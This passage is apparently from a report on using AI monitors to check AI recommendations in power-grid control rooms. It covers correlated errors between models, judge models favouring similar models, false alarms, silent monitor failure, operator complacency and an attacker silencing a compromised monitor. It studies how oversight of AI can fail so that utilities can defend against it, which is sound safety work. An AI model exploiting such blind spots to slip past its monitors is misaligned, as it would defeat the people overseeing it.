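where p is the average failure probability and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. A variance cannot be negative, so in this model the two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The prediction is exact only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 90 percent of cases are easy and 10 percent are hard, and that the AI and its monitor each fail with probability 0.001 on easy cases and 0.091 on hard ones. Each has an average failure probability of 0.01, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail in 0.01 percent of them. If their failures are independent only within each group, the joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.083 percent, which is about eight times as high. The correlation between their failures is then only about 0.07.

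Now suppose the AI has these two failure rates and is checked by a less reliable monitor, which misses 5 percent of unsafe actions in easy cases and 55 percent in hard ones, but still 10 percent on average. Unsafe actions then get past the monitor in about 0.5 percent of all cases, five times the figure from multiplying the two average failure rates, and 99 percent of these are hard cases. On a grid, hard cases might be days with several lines out for maintenance, or storms for which there is little past data, so the monitor would be least reliable when the grid's margin is smallest.

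### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By 1986, some engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and accepting the majority's answer, which works best if the versions fail independently. That year, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions written by separate teams fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

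Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further tests and compared the results with a reference program's.

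Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently (calculated from Knight and Leveson's published statistics). On two tests, eight versions failed together. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, the shared faults all involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. In one shared fault, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision.

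Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers published a rebuttal. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a new test, giving the original specification to AI agents that write software. They tried 69 configurations, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a version that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty versions made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

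Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one very poor version had failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single versions would have been about 173. Voting therefore did more to remove one version's unusual errors than the errors that many versions shared.

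### Shared errors among language models

A utility that uses a second language model as a reviewer relies on different models having different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers from 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models to about 14,000. In the group of 349, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choice. In the group of 71, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

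Shared mistakes are a direct problem for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the AI's. If both produce the same wrong answer, the match looks like confirmation, and the monitor doesn't issue the warning it would if their wrong answers differed.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A utility that relied on company names to choose a different model would not have noticed this overlap.

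Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied similarity with a measure that allows for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Independent models score zero. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain this trend, so Eckhardt and Lee's mechanism may be only part of the reason. Similar training could be another part, but the study did not establish a cause.

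Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation was 0.84, and the link remained after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One judge marked 71 percent of a small model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger model's, although the small model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41 percent against 51 percent). The small model was from the judge's own family and the larger one was not.

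Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. These errors were about as closely related as those of three models from a single company, Google.

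Forecasts can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Grid forecasting tools use different methods and data, so the 0.77 figure does not apply to them. But the finding does give a company like ERCOT, which averages several machine-learning forecasts, a reason to check how often those forecasts miss in the same direction.

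None of these studies examined a primary AI and its monitor on a power grid. They used exam questions and written answers, which are very different from switching schedules, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a utility's AI and its monitor would make the same mistakes. They are still a reason for a utility to measure this.

### What the AI and its monitor share in a control room

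A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause defeats two or more safeguards that were meant to be independent. This happened with conventional software at FirstEnergy in 2003, when the backup server took over the main server's programs, including the frozen alarm program.

Reliability engineers often describe such failures with the beta factor, β, the share of a system's failures that come from a shared cause. For two similar systems that each fail with probability p,

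P(both) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers failures from the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. If p is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, both fail in about 0.108 percent of cases, compared with 0.01 percent under independence. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. Adding a third copy would lower the figure only to about 0.100 percent, because the shared cause would make that copy fail too. Halving β would help a utility much more, since it would roughly halve the risk.

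Ghanem lists six things that AI systems checking each other may share, including training data, model ancestry and the written specification. In a control room, they may also share measurements and software. The table adapts the idea to a power grid.

| Shared cause | How it can mislead both systems | A way to reduce the sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A faulty meter or an outdated switch position reaches both | Give the monitor separate measurements, such as phasor data |
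| State estimator | Both start from the same wrong estimate | Let the monitor also read the raw data, including readings the estimator discarded |
| Training data | Neither model has seen enough storms or unusual outages | Add a check that does not depend on training |
| Vendor | One team's misunderstanding of the grid's rules enters both products | Use a different supplier, and have the utility's engineers write the monitor's requirements |
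| Base model | Both products adapt the same language model and inherit its weaknesses | Require vendors to name the base model, and test for shared errors |
| Software update | One faulty update changes or stops both at once | Update them on different days, with tests in between |
| Limits and settings | A line rating is too high, so both treat an overload as safe | Have a second engineer compare ratings with the equipment records |

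These causes can also combine. A utility might buy its AI and monitor from competing companies that adapted the same base model, then feed both products data from the same state estimator. The purchasing records would list two suppliers, but a single wrong estimate or a weakness in the base model could still cause both products to fail.

### What diversity buys

Using different systems reduces shared failures, but less than if the systems failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They combined three or five programs by majority vote and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The groups achieved 43 to 44 percent of that possible improvement, and less than 30 percent when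 one model wrote all the programs. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

Adding more models gives diminishing returns. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The main group of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provide about as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent.

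When there are three or more layers, measuring how closely the errors of each pair are correlated may understate the risk that all the layers fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, although statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.3 percent. The finding is tentative because it rests on 17 problems and comes from a single-author company preprint. It suggests that a utility with an AI and two monitors should count how often all three fail together, as well as comparing them in pairs.

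A less accurate reviewer may catch more of the primary model's errors than a more accurate one if its own errors are different. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. The table applies the joint-failure formula to their averages, for a primary model that is wrong 8 percent of the time. The results are approximate because the averages come from slightly different groups of models.

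| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with the primary model | Primary model's errors it misses | Correct answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | about 60% | about 4% |
| A smaller open model | 34% | 0.07 | about 45% | about 33% |

The weaker reviewer misses fewer errors but also objects to a third of the correct answers, which would be hard to tolerate in a control room. A utility therefore needs to consider both accuracy and independence when choosing a monitor.

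If the AI and its monitor use deliberately different methods, fewer unsafe actions could in theory get through than if their mistakes were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that Littlewood and Miller's extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model allows for this, though experimental evidence is scarce. Each system must be strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all cases involve unusual grid arrangements, in which the AI is unsafe 1.9 percent of the time and the monitor misses 2 percent of unsafe actions. In the other half, the AI is unsafe only 0.1 percent of the time, but the monitor misses 18 percent of unsafe actions. The averages are still 1 and 10 percent, but unsafe actions get through in only 0.028 percent of cases, less than a third of the 0.1 percent expected if the mistakes were independent.

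### What safety standards demand on separation

Other industries have long had rules for keeping a protective system separate from the system it protects against. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is the equivalent for process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. Their approach is a useful guide for AI in a grid control room, although neither standard was written for it.

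IEC 61508 requires the systems that protect against a control system's failures to be independent of it, unless engineers build the control system to the standard's safety requirements. IEC 61511 has a similar rule for a plant's ordinary control system. It also requires companies to assess whether failures with a common cause across the layers of protection are rare enough to support the risk reduction the companies claim. A sensor may not serve both control and protection if its failure could both create a danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

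This last rule, applied to a grid, would raise doubts about an AI and a monitor that share one state estimator. A wrong estimate could lead the AI to propose an unsafe action and prevent the monitor from catching it, as the outdated breaker status did in the busbar example. The utility would need to give the monitor other data or show that the remaining risk is small enough.

IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction that a company can claim for protection built into an ordinary control system to a factor of ten. The utility in the opening example claims this full amount for its monitor. If the monitor has not gone through the development and testing that the standard requires of a safety system, the claim is at the limit even before shared errors are considered.

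The standards do not provide a ready-made β for two AI models. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating β, but only for hardware failures. It controls software faults mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and verify software. This approach suits learned models poorly, since much of their behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can inspect line by line.

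An AI and its monitor can make the same mistakes even when they come from separate organisations. Ghanem explains that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still use the same base model. Testing can reveal a strong correlation between their systems' failures, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare.

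### Why a physics check fails differently

A second learned model may have been trained on the same kind of data as the first and may do poorly on the same unusual cases. A physics check calculates flows from circuit laws, so it does not rely on past examples. If the AI has correct data but makes a bad choice in an unfamiliar storm, the check can still find the resulting overload. Ghanem makes the same distinction for software, where fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots within the types of fault they cover.

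The check's weaknesses, such as wrong measurements or a wrong grid model, are also easier to list. When one of these causes an error, the check may miss every case, so a utility can learn little from the average miss rate.

Suppose the AI proposes an unsafe action in 1 percent of cases. In three quarters of these it makes a poor choice from correct data, and in the rest it receives wrong data. A physics check that uses the same data might catch 99 percent of the poor choices but none of the actions based on wrong data. Unsafe actions would then get through in about 0.26 percent of all cases, almost always because of wrong data. Improving the physics check would therefore achieve very little, but a separate check of the measurements that caught 80 percent of the wrong data would reduce the figure to about 0.06 percent.

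This is a reason to choose monitors that each cover a different cause of failure. A language model that reads maintenance logs could be worthwhile even if many of its errors resemble the primary AI's, because the logs contain facts that the physics check never receives. Its value would come more from this information than from being a second model.

A physics check can also become less independent if a language model writes its code, because the code may contain the kind of mistake that many versions shared in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Engineers can guard against this by comparing the check's results with an established simulator's, including for rare conditions that the first 200 tests might not contain.

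## False alarms, unneeded interventions and the new failures a monitor brings

Even if a monitor's mistakes are independent of the primary AI's, it can still do harm by raising *false alarms*, which are warnings about safe actions or blocks on them. Because nearly all of a good AI's recommendations are safe, even an accurate monitor will usually be wrong when it warns about an action or blocks it.

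### Nine real alarms in 209

Suppose a primary AI makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. The monitor catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones (2 percent of 9,990), so only 4.3 percent of its 209 alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

where π is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, s is the share of unsafe ones the monitor catches and f is the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. The table changes one of these at a time.

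| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| The monitor catches every unsafe action | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| A worse AI, with 50 unsafe recommendations | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| A better AI, with 1 unsafe recommendation | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |

Flagging fewer safe actions raises the share of alarms that are real much more than catching more unsafe ones does. If a utility replaces its AI with one that takes fewer unsafe actions and keeps the same monitor, an even smaller share of the alarms will be real.

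A monitor can save a great deal of work even if 96 percent of its alarms are false. At three minutes per check, following up all 209 alarms takes about ten and a half hours, or 70 minutes for each unsafe action found. Checking all 10,000 recommendations by hand would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of the ten unsafe actions. Both times per unsafe action assume that a check always finds the problem. Under the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × L > c, an alarm is worth checking whenever the loss from an unsafe action would be more than about 23 times the cost of the check.

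### What operators do with alarms that are mostly false

An operator who receives ten recommendations a shift will see an alarm about once in five shifts and a real one about once in 111. There is a 41 percent chance that the first 20 alarms, spread over nearly 100 shifts, will all be false. An operator who saw only false alarms in that time might reasonably conclude that the monitor does not work. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to alarms that have usually been false.

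The studies of grid operators described earlier did not test this effect, so it is uncertain how strong it would be with an AI monitor in a control room. The engineer who tried ACAT soon came to distrust it, but that is one person's reaction to poor advice, which is not quite the same as a false alarm. The Imperial Irrigation District's contingency warnings in the summer of 2011 were correct, but the failure they described did not happen until the day of the blackout, so the warnings may have come to seem routine.

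An imperfect monitor might, however, keep operators more alert than a nearly perfect one. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a 2024 study of double inspection in which people check images one after the other, notes that earlier work found no drop in effort when the partner was only moderately reliable. A poor partner could even make people try harder. But an operator can try harder in general and still ignore the alarms, so a utility would need to measure both effort and responses to alarms.

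### When automatic blocking does net harm

A warning costs a few minutes of attention. A monitor that blocks actions automatically imposes a larger cost each time it is wrong, because the utility loses a safe and useful action. Let *H* be the harm from an unsafe action that goes ahead and *B* the cost of an unneeded block. Blocking is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its mistakes:

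sπH > f(1 − π)B,  or  B/H < sπ / [f(1 − π)]

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 9 divided by 200, or about 4.5 percent. The monitor does net harm if an unneeded block causes more than 4.5 percent as much harm as an unsafe action.

Suppose an unsafe action would cost $1 million on average, and over 10,000 recommendations a monitor blocks nine unsafe actions, preventing $9 million of harm, but also makes 200 unneeded blocks. If each unneeded block forces the utility to buy $20,000 of redispatch, the total is $4 million and the monitor is worth having. At $60,000 each, the total is $12 million, and the utility would do better without automatic blocking. The same monitor could still be useful if it only issued warnings.

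The calculation assumes that a correct block does no harm. But the original problem remains after a block, and someone has to find another remedy. Accounting for this lowers the threshold slightly, to 4.3 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have caught the nine unsafe actions without the monitor. If operators would have caught some of them, the monitor prevents less harm and its false alarms are harder to justify.

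A compromise is to hold the action until the operator either confirms the block or releases the action. An unneeded block then does much less harm, because the operator can undo it as soon as they have checked the action. But 96 percent of the holds would be mistaken, so an operator who released every one without checking would nearly always be right, yet would let all nine unsafe actions through.

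### Emergencies, when refusing to act is dangerous

On an ordinary evening, if a monitor blocks a switching plan, the operator usually pays for redispatch instead. In the hotter of the two overloads in the earlier time budget, redispatch was too slow, and only a prepared switching action would have been fast enough. If a monitor wrongly blocks that action, the operator may have to disconnect customers. The unneeded block could then do a third or half as much harm as an unsafe action, far above 4.5 percent.

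The other quantities change too. An AI is more likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to block more of its recommendations. But a monitor may also be less accurate then, and flag many safe actions because they look unusual. The table gives illustrative figures for 10,000 recommendations, 2 percent of which are unsafe in an emergency.

| Conditions | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Highest tolerable B/H |
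|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Emergency, monitor as accurate as before | 180 of 200 | 196 | 92% |
| Emergency, monitor catches 70% and wrongly flags 20% | 140 of 200 | 1,960 | 7% |

If the monitor stays accurate in an emergency, automatic blocking is easier to justify then than on a normal day, even though each mistake does more harm. If its false alarms rise tenfold, blocking does more harm than good under any plausible estimate of the harm from each mistake. A utility therefore cannot use the monitor's average performance to decide whether to allow automatic blocking in emergencies, because that average comes almost entirely from ordinary days.

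A monitor can also use the wrong comparison. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 120, and the AI proposes a switching action that would bring it down to 104. A check that rejects any plan with a line above its limit will block this one and leave the line at 120. In an emergency, the monitor should compare the action with doing nothing, and block only if

p / (1 − p) > B/H

where p is the probability that the flagged action is unsafe. If p is 10 percent, the left side is about 0.11, which justifies a block that costs a twentieth of the possible harm but not one that costs a third.

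How much harm a refusal does also depends on what other actions are available. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC found forced outages made conventional power plants unavailable 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, above the usual 7 to 8 percent. These outages leave operators with fewer reserves and fewer plants to redispatch, which makes a wrongly blocked switching action harder to replace.

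### What protection relays show about automatic safeguards

Grid companies have decades of experience with automatic safeguards. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations for 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent. The rates below are calculated from its counts.

| Area | Misoperations | Protection operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions, 2020 | 1,170 | 18,296 | 6.4% |
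| All regions, 2024 | 1,085 | 19,370 | 5.6% |
| Northeast, 2024 | 191 | 1,559 | 12.3% |
| ReliabilityFirst's region, 2024 | 134 | 1,843 | 7.3% |
| Midwest, 2024 | 191 | 3,107 | 6.1% |
| West, 2024 | 213 | 4,698 | 4.5% |
| Southeast, 2024 | 250 | 5,703 | 4.4% |
| Texas, 2024 | 106 | 2,460 | 4.3% |

Newer regional figures are in the same range. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* gives 6.0 percent for Texas in 2025 and a five-year average of 5.5 percent. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* (Bernhagen) projects a 2025 rate for the Midwest similar to the previous year's. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 4.3 percent for the West in the last quarter of 2025.

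These rates also have a base-rate problem. If a utility trims its trees and so has fewer faults, its relays have fewer occasions to act correctly, and the misoperation rate can rise even though no relay has become worse. NERC attributes the Northeast's high rate partly to fewer operations and partly to a rise in misoperations from flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment, among other causes. ReliabilityFirst sees the same effect over the year, with higher rates in quarters with fewer faults from lightning and vegetation.

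Most misoperations are unneeded interventions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* finds that unnecessary trips, in which a relay disconnects equipment without good reason, are "by far the leading category". In the western figures for late 2025, only six of 53 misoperations were failures or delays in disconnecting equipment during a fault.

Those six were more serious because, as WECC explains, in such cases the fault stays on the grid longer and more distant relays have to clear it. NERC's impact score for misoperations runs from about 0.30 to 1. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case that scored 0.94, in which protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault and the generator could have been damaged.

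This balance makes sense under the break-even rule. A grid that meets the N-1 rule can lose any single line safely, so an unneeded disconnection usually does little harm, while an uncleared fault can destroy equipment. Accepting many unneeded trips to avoid one missed fault is therefore reasonable. When the grid is already under stress, however, losing one more line may start a cascade. Misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024. This shows that safeguards often act wrongly when other things are going wrong too, although misoperations did not necessarily cause all 34 events.

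Like protection systems, AI monitors can act without a person's approval, can err by acting or by failing to act, and depend on thresholds that people choose. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) attributes 41 percent of western misoperations to incorrect settings, although such cause codes depend on how investigators define them. People can also set a monitor's alarm threshold incorrectly.

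The comparison with a relay fails because a short circuit is easy to recognise, usually producing a current far above normal, while an unsafe switching plan can look much like a safe one. If about 5 percent of a relay's interventions are unneeded, an AI monitor that still catches nine of the ten unsafe recommendations could flag no more than one safe recommendation in 21,000 to do as well. The monitor in the example flags one in 50.

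An AI monitor's mistakes are also harder to learn from than a relay's. When a relay trips a healthy line, people notice, and engineers can examine recordings of the fault currents. When a monitor blocks a safe recommendation, nothing happens on the grid, so nobody finds out unless someone later simulates the action. ReliabilityFirst reports that relay misoperations in its region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and attributes the drop partly to its quarterly reviews of companies' reports. A control room that receives 20 AI recommendations a day would need about 500 days to collect the ten unsafe ones in the example, so a single utility would learn slowly on its own.

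### Silent failure, and why fewer alarms make it harder to notice

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators discovered in 2003. In the starting example, an alarm comes once in about 48 recommendations, so an operator would need 15 shifts without one before the silence became suspicious (a working monitor would have less than a 5 percent chance of going that long without an alarm). If engineers improved the monitor until half its alarms were real, the same test would take about 167 shifts. Reducing false alarms is still desirable, but operators can then no longer rely on ordinary alarms to show that the monitor is running.

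The remedy is to test the monitor, for example by sending it a known unsafe plan every hour and checking that it flags the plan. Confirming that the program is running is not enough, as the same case showed. The test plans must also be clearly separate from real ones, so that nobody carries one out.

Conventional control room software still fails fairly often. NERC recorded 42 significant events in 2024 in which a control room lost some functions of its energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. In 27 of them, operators lost monitoring or control completely. None of the 42 led to the loss of a line, a generator or a customer's supply. From 2020 to 2024, the average outage of these systems lasted 77 minutes, and software was the largest cause.

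Some of these failures came from attempts to monitor more of the grid. Ten of the 2024 events affected the state estimator or contingency analysis, up from six the year before, and NERC names the modelling of neighbouring grids as the main contributor. Many companies have extended their models beyond their own area to see how a neighbour's outage would affect them. The larger models also bring more inaccurate data, more mistakes about which equipment is connected and more communication problems. An AI monitor that needs extra data feeds would bring similar risks.

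### Two controllers that work against each other

A monitor that can take control may conflict with the AI even if both work as designed. Suppose a line is 10 megawatts over its target, and two controllers each measure the excess once a minute and correct it by changing the output of different batteries. If each removes a share *k* of the excess, the next value is

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k₁ − k₂) eₜ

A controller with k = 1.2 corrects slightly too much, but alone it settles quickly, from 10 megawatts to −2 and then 0.4. Two of them together produce 10, −14, 19.6 and −27.4, a swing that grows until something disconnects. Testing each controller alone would not reveal the problem. Real controllers are more complicated, but this can happen whenever two of them respond to the same measurement without accounting for each other's corrections.

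Conventional equipment has conflicts of this kind. ReliabilityFirst lists protection whose design did not account for switching at the substation as one cause of misoperations on capacitor banks. An AI that rearranged substations more often than people do could create more such cases, because engineers set many relays for the usual arrangements.

Giving only one controller authority at a time avoids the growing swing. One way to do this is to make a takeover last until the operator releases it, as described earlier for transmission switching. Permanently disabling one system also ends the conflict, but it removes a safeguard, as with the inactive emergency braking in Uber's test car.

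### More software and more ways in

Every monitor adds programs, accounts, network connections and updates that a utility has to maintain. Small administrative mistakes can have large effects. NERC describes control rooms that lost both monitoring and control of the grid because the communication link between two control centres failed, partly because the licence for its secure connection had expired. Another company lost both when it replaced a failed satellite clock and set up the time signal incorrectly. If a utility lets its AI act only while the monitor is available, an expired licence for the monitor could stop the AI as well.

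An attacker who gained control of the monitor could also silence its warnings or block safe actions during an emergency. The risk grows with the monitor's authority. A monitor that only issues warnings can receive copies of the data over a one-way connection and needs no access to equipment, but one that takes control needs permission to send commands, which gives an intruder another route to the grid. A utility should count this risk against automatic takeover, even if the takeover itself works well.

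### Watching less because something else is watching

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He gave three reasons, which apply to grid monitors as follows:

- *Common-mode error* (another name for common-cause failure): an added safeguard can bring in a new weakness that defeats the others too. A monitor that gives an attacker access to the AI as well is an example.
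- *Social shirking*: people do less because they expect someone else to do the work. An operator may approve a plan because the monitor did not object.
- *Overcompensation*: people take larger risks because they feel better protected. In the starting example, the monitor reduces the unsafe actions that reach the grid from ten to one. If the utility then lets the AI make ten times as many decisions, ten get through again.

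The design writer Don Norman supported Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and added that many attempts to improve safety weaken a system. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three ideas in a computer simulation that added guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation depends on the behaviour its author builds in, so the results show that the argument is consistent but not how often such failures occur.

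The main reply is that the argument does not show that adding safeguards is a mistake. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan accepts this. The arguments show that the number of guards needs careful thought. A larger force could still bring a substantial benefit, but finding out whether it does requires measurement.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) provides one such measurement. Students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software recorded where they looked and for how long. Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects it had found marked in red. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session,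 but in the last quarter it missed five defects.

The 42 people in the final analysis searched for about as long and uncovered about as much of the images whether they worked alone or with the robot. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. But those who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, while those who worked with the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a utility that records which screens its operators open could conclude that they are still checking when their attention has dropped.

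The evidence is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants were students, the robot only simulated inspecting the boards, and the session lasted about 90 minutes. An earlier experiment, in which people packed gift bags with a robot or alone, found no difference in performance. But in a study where two people checked chemical products in turn, the second person checked less often over time when the first made almost no errors.

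The robot experiment also supports Bunn's side. People working alone missed about 20 percent of all defects, and the robot missed 5 of 96, or about 5 percent. If the participants left the robot's correct marks in place, a person and the robot together missed an average of 1.7 of 96, or less than 2 percent. Reduced attention roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7, but the pair still did much better than either alone.

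The same comparison can be made for a grid monitor. The additional share of unsafe actions that it stops is

g = s·r + (1 − s)h₁ − h₀

where r is the share of real alarms that lead to the action being stopped, h₀ is the share of unsafe actions that operators catch without a monitor, and h₁ is the share they still catch among those the monitor does not flag. Suppose operators would catch 40 percent without a monitor, but only 10 percent of the unflagged ones once they have it. If the monitor blocks automatically, r is 1 and g is 0.51, so it stops about five more unsafe actions out of ten, not nine. The tolerable cost of an unneeded block falls from 4.5 to about 2.6 percent of the harm of an unsafe action. If the monitor only warns, operators must follow up at least 43 percent of the real alarms properly, or more unsafe actions will reach the grid than before.

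### Conditions under which a monitor lowers total risk

A monitor lowers total risk if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false alarms and the harm from its own failures. A utility has good reason to expect this if:

1. The monitor catches a large share of the unsafe actions that this particular AI proposes, including those caused by wrong data.
2. An unneeded block costs less than the break-even value, which the utility has calculated separately for ordinary days and emergencies.
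3. In an emergency, the monitor weighs an action against doing nothing, and the operator can override a block in the time available.
4. Operators follow up enough of its warnings, and still check enough of what it does not flag, to keep g above zero.
5. Regular tests with known unsafe plans reveal a failed monitor within minutes or hours, and the operator is told at once.
6. Only one controller has authority over a piece of equipment at a time, and existing protection stays switched on.
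7. The monitor has no more access to equipment than its task requires, and the control room can run the grid safely without it.
8. The utility does not use the monitor as a reason to reduce staff, operate closer to limits or give the AI more authority before it has measured the benefit.

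## Testing the AI, the monitor and the operator together

Several of the conditions for a useful monitor depend on how the AI, the monitor and the operator affect one another, so a utility cannot confirm them by testing the three separately. Suppose the AI proposes an unsafe action in 1 percent of cases, the monitor misses 10 percent of a prepared set of unsafe actions, and operators working without a monitor miss 60 percent. If someone stops every unsafe action the monitor flags, multiplying these figures suggests that an unsafe action will get through in 0.06 percent of cases, or about one in 1,700. But the monitor may miss 60 percent of this AI's errors, as in the earlier example of a weak correlation, and operators who rely on the monitor may miss 90 percent of what it lets through. The true rate is then 0.54 percent, or about one in 185, even though each separate test was accurate.

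Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly note that an alarm system's effect on risk depends partly on its display and on the operators' training. A new alarm system is easy to assess only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one. They also warn that calculating a system's reliability from its parts requires a model of how the parts fit together. Engineers often derive that model from the design, so it may leave out the same things the design does.

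A flaw in how the parts of a system interact can defeat a working monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 in which two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated as healthier. That computer gave correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the cockpit warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed, so testing the device alone would not have revealed the flaw.

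Benchmarks for grid AI usually test one component rather than the AI, monitor and operator together. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) gives an AI agent a power system study and a set of tools, records every step and has a hidden evaluator score the result. It can also repeat a test with altered prompts or scenarios to check whether the agent is consistent. The results help a utility choose an AI, but do not show what an operator would do with the agent's answer.

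### When neighbouring companies use AI too

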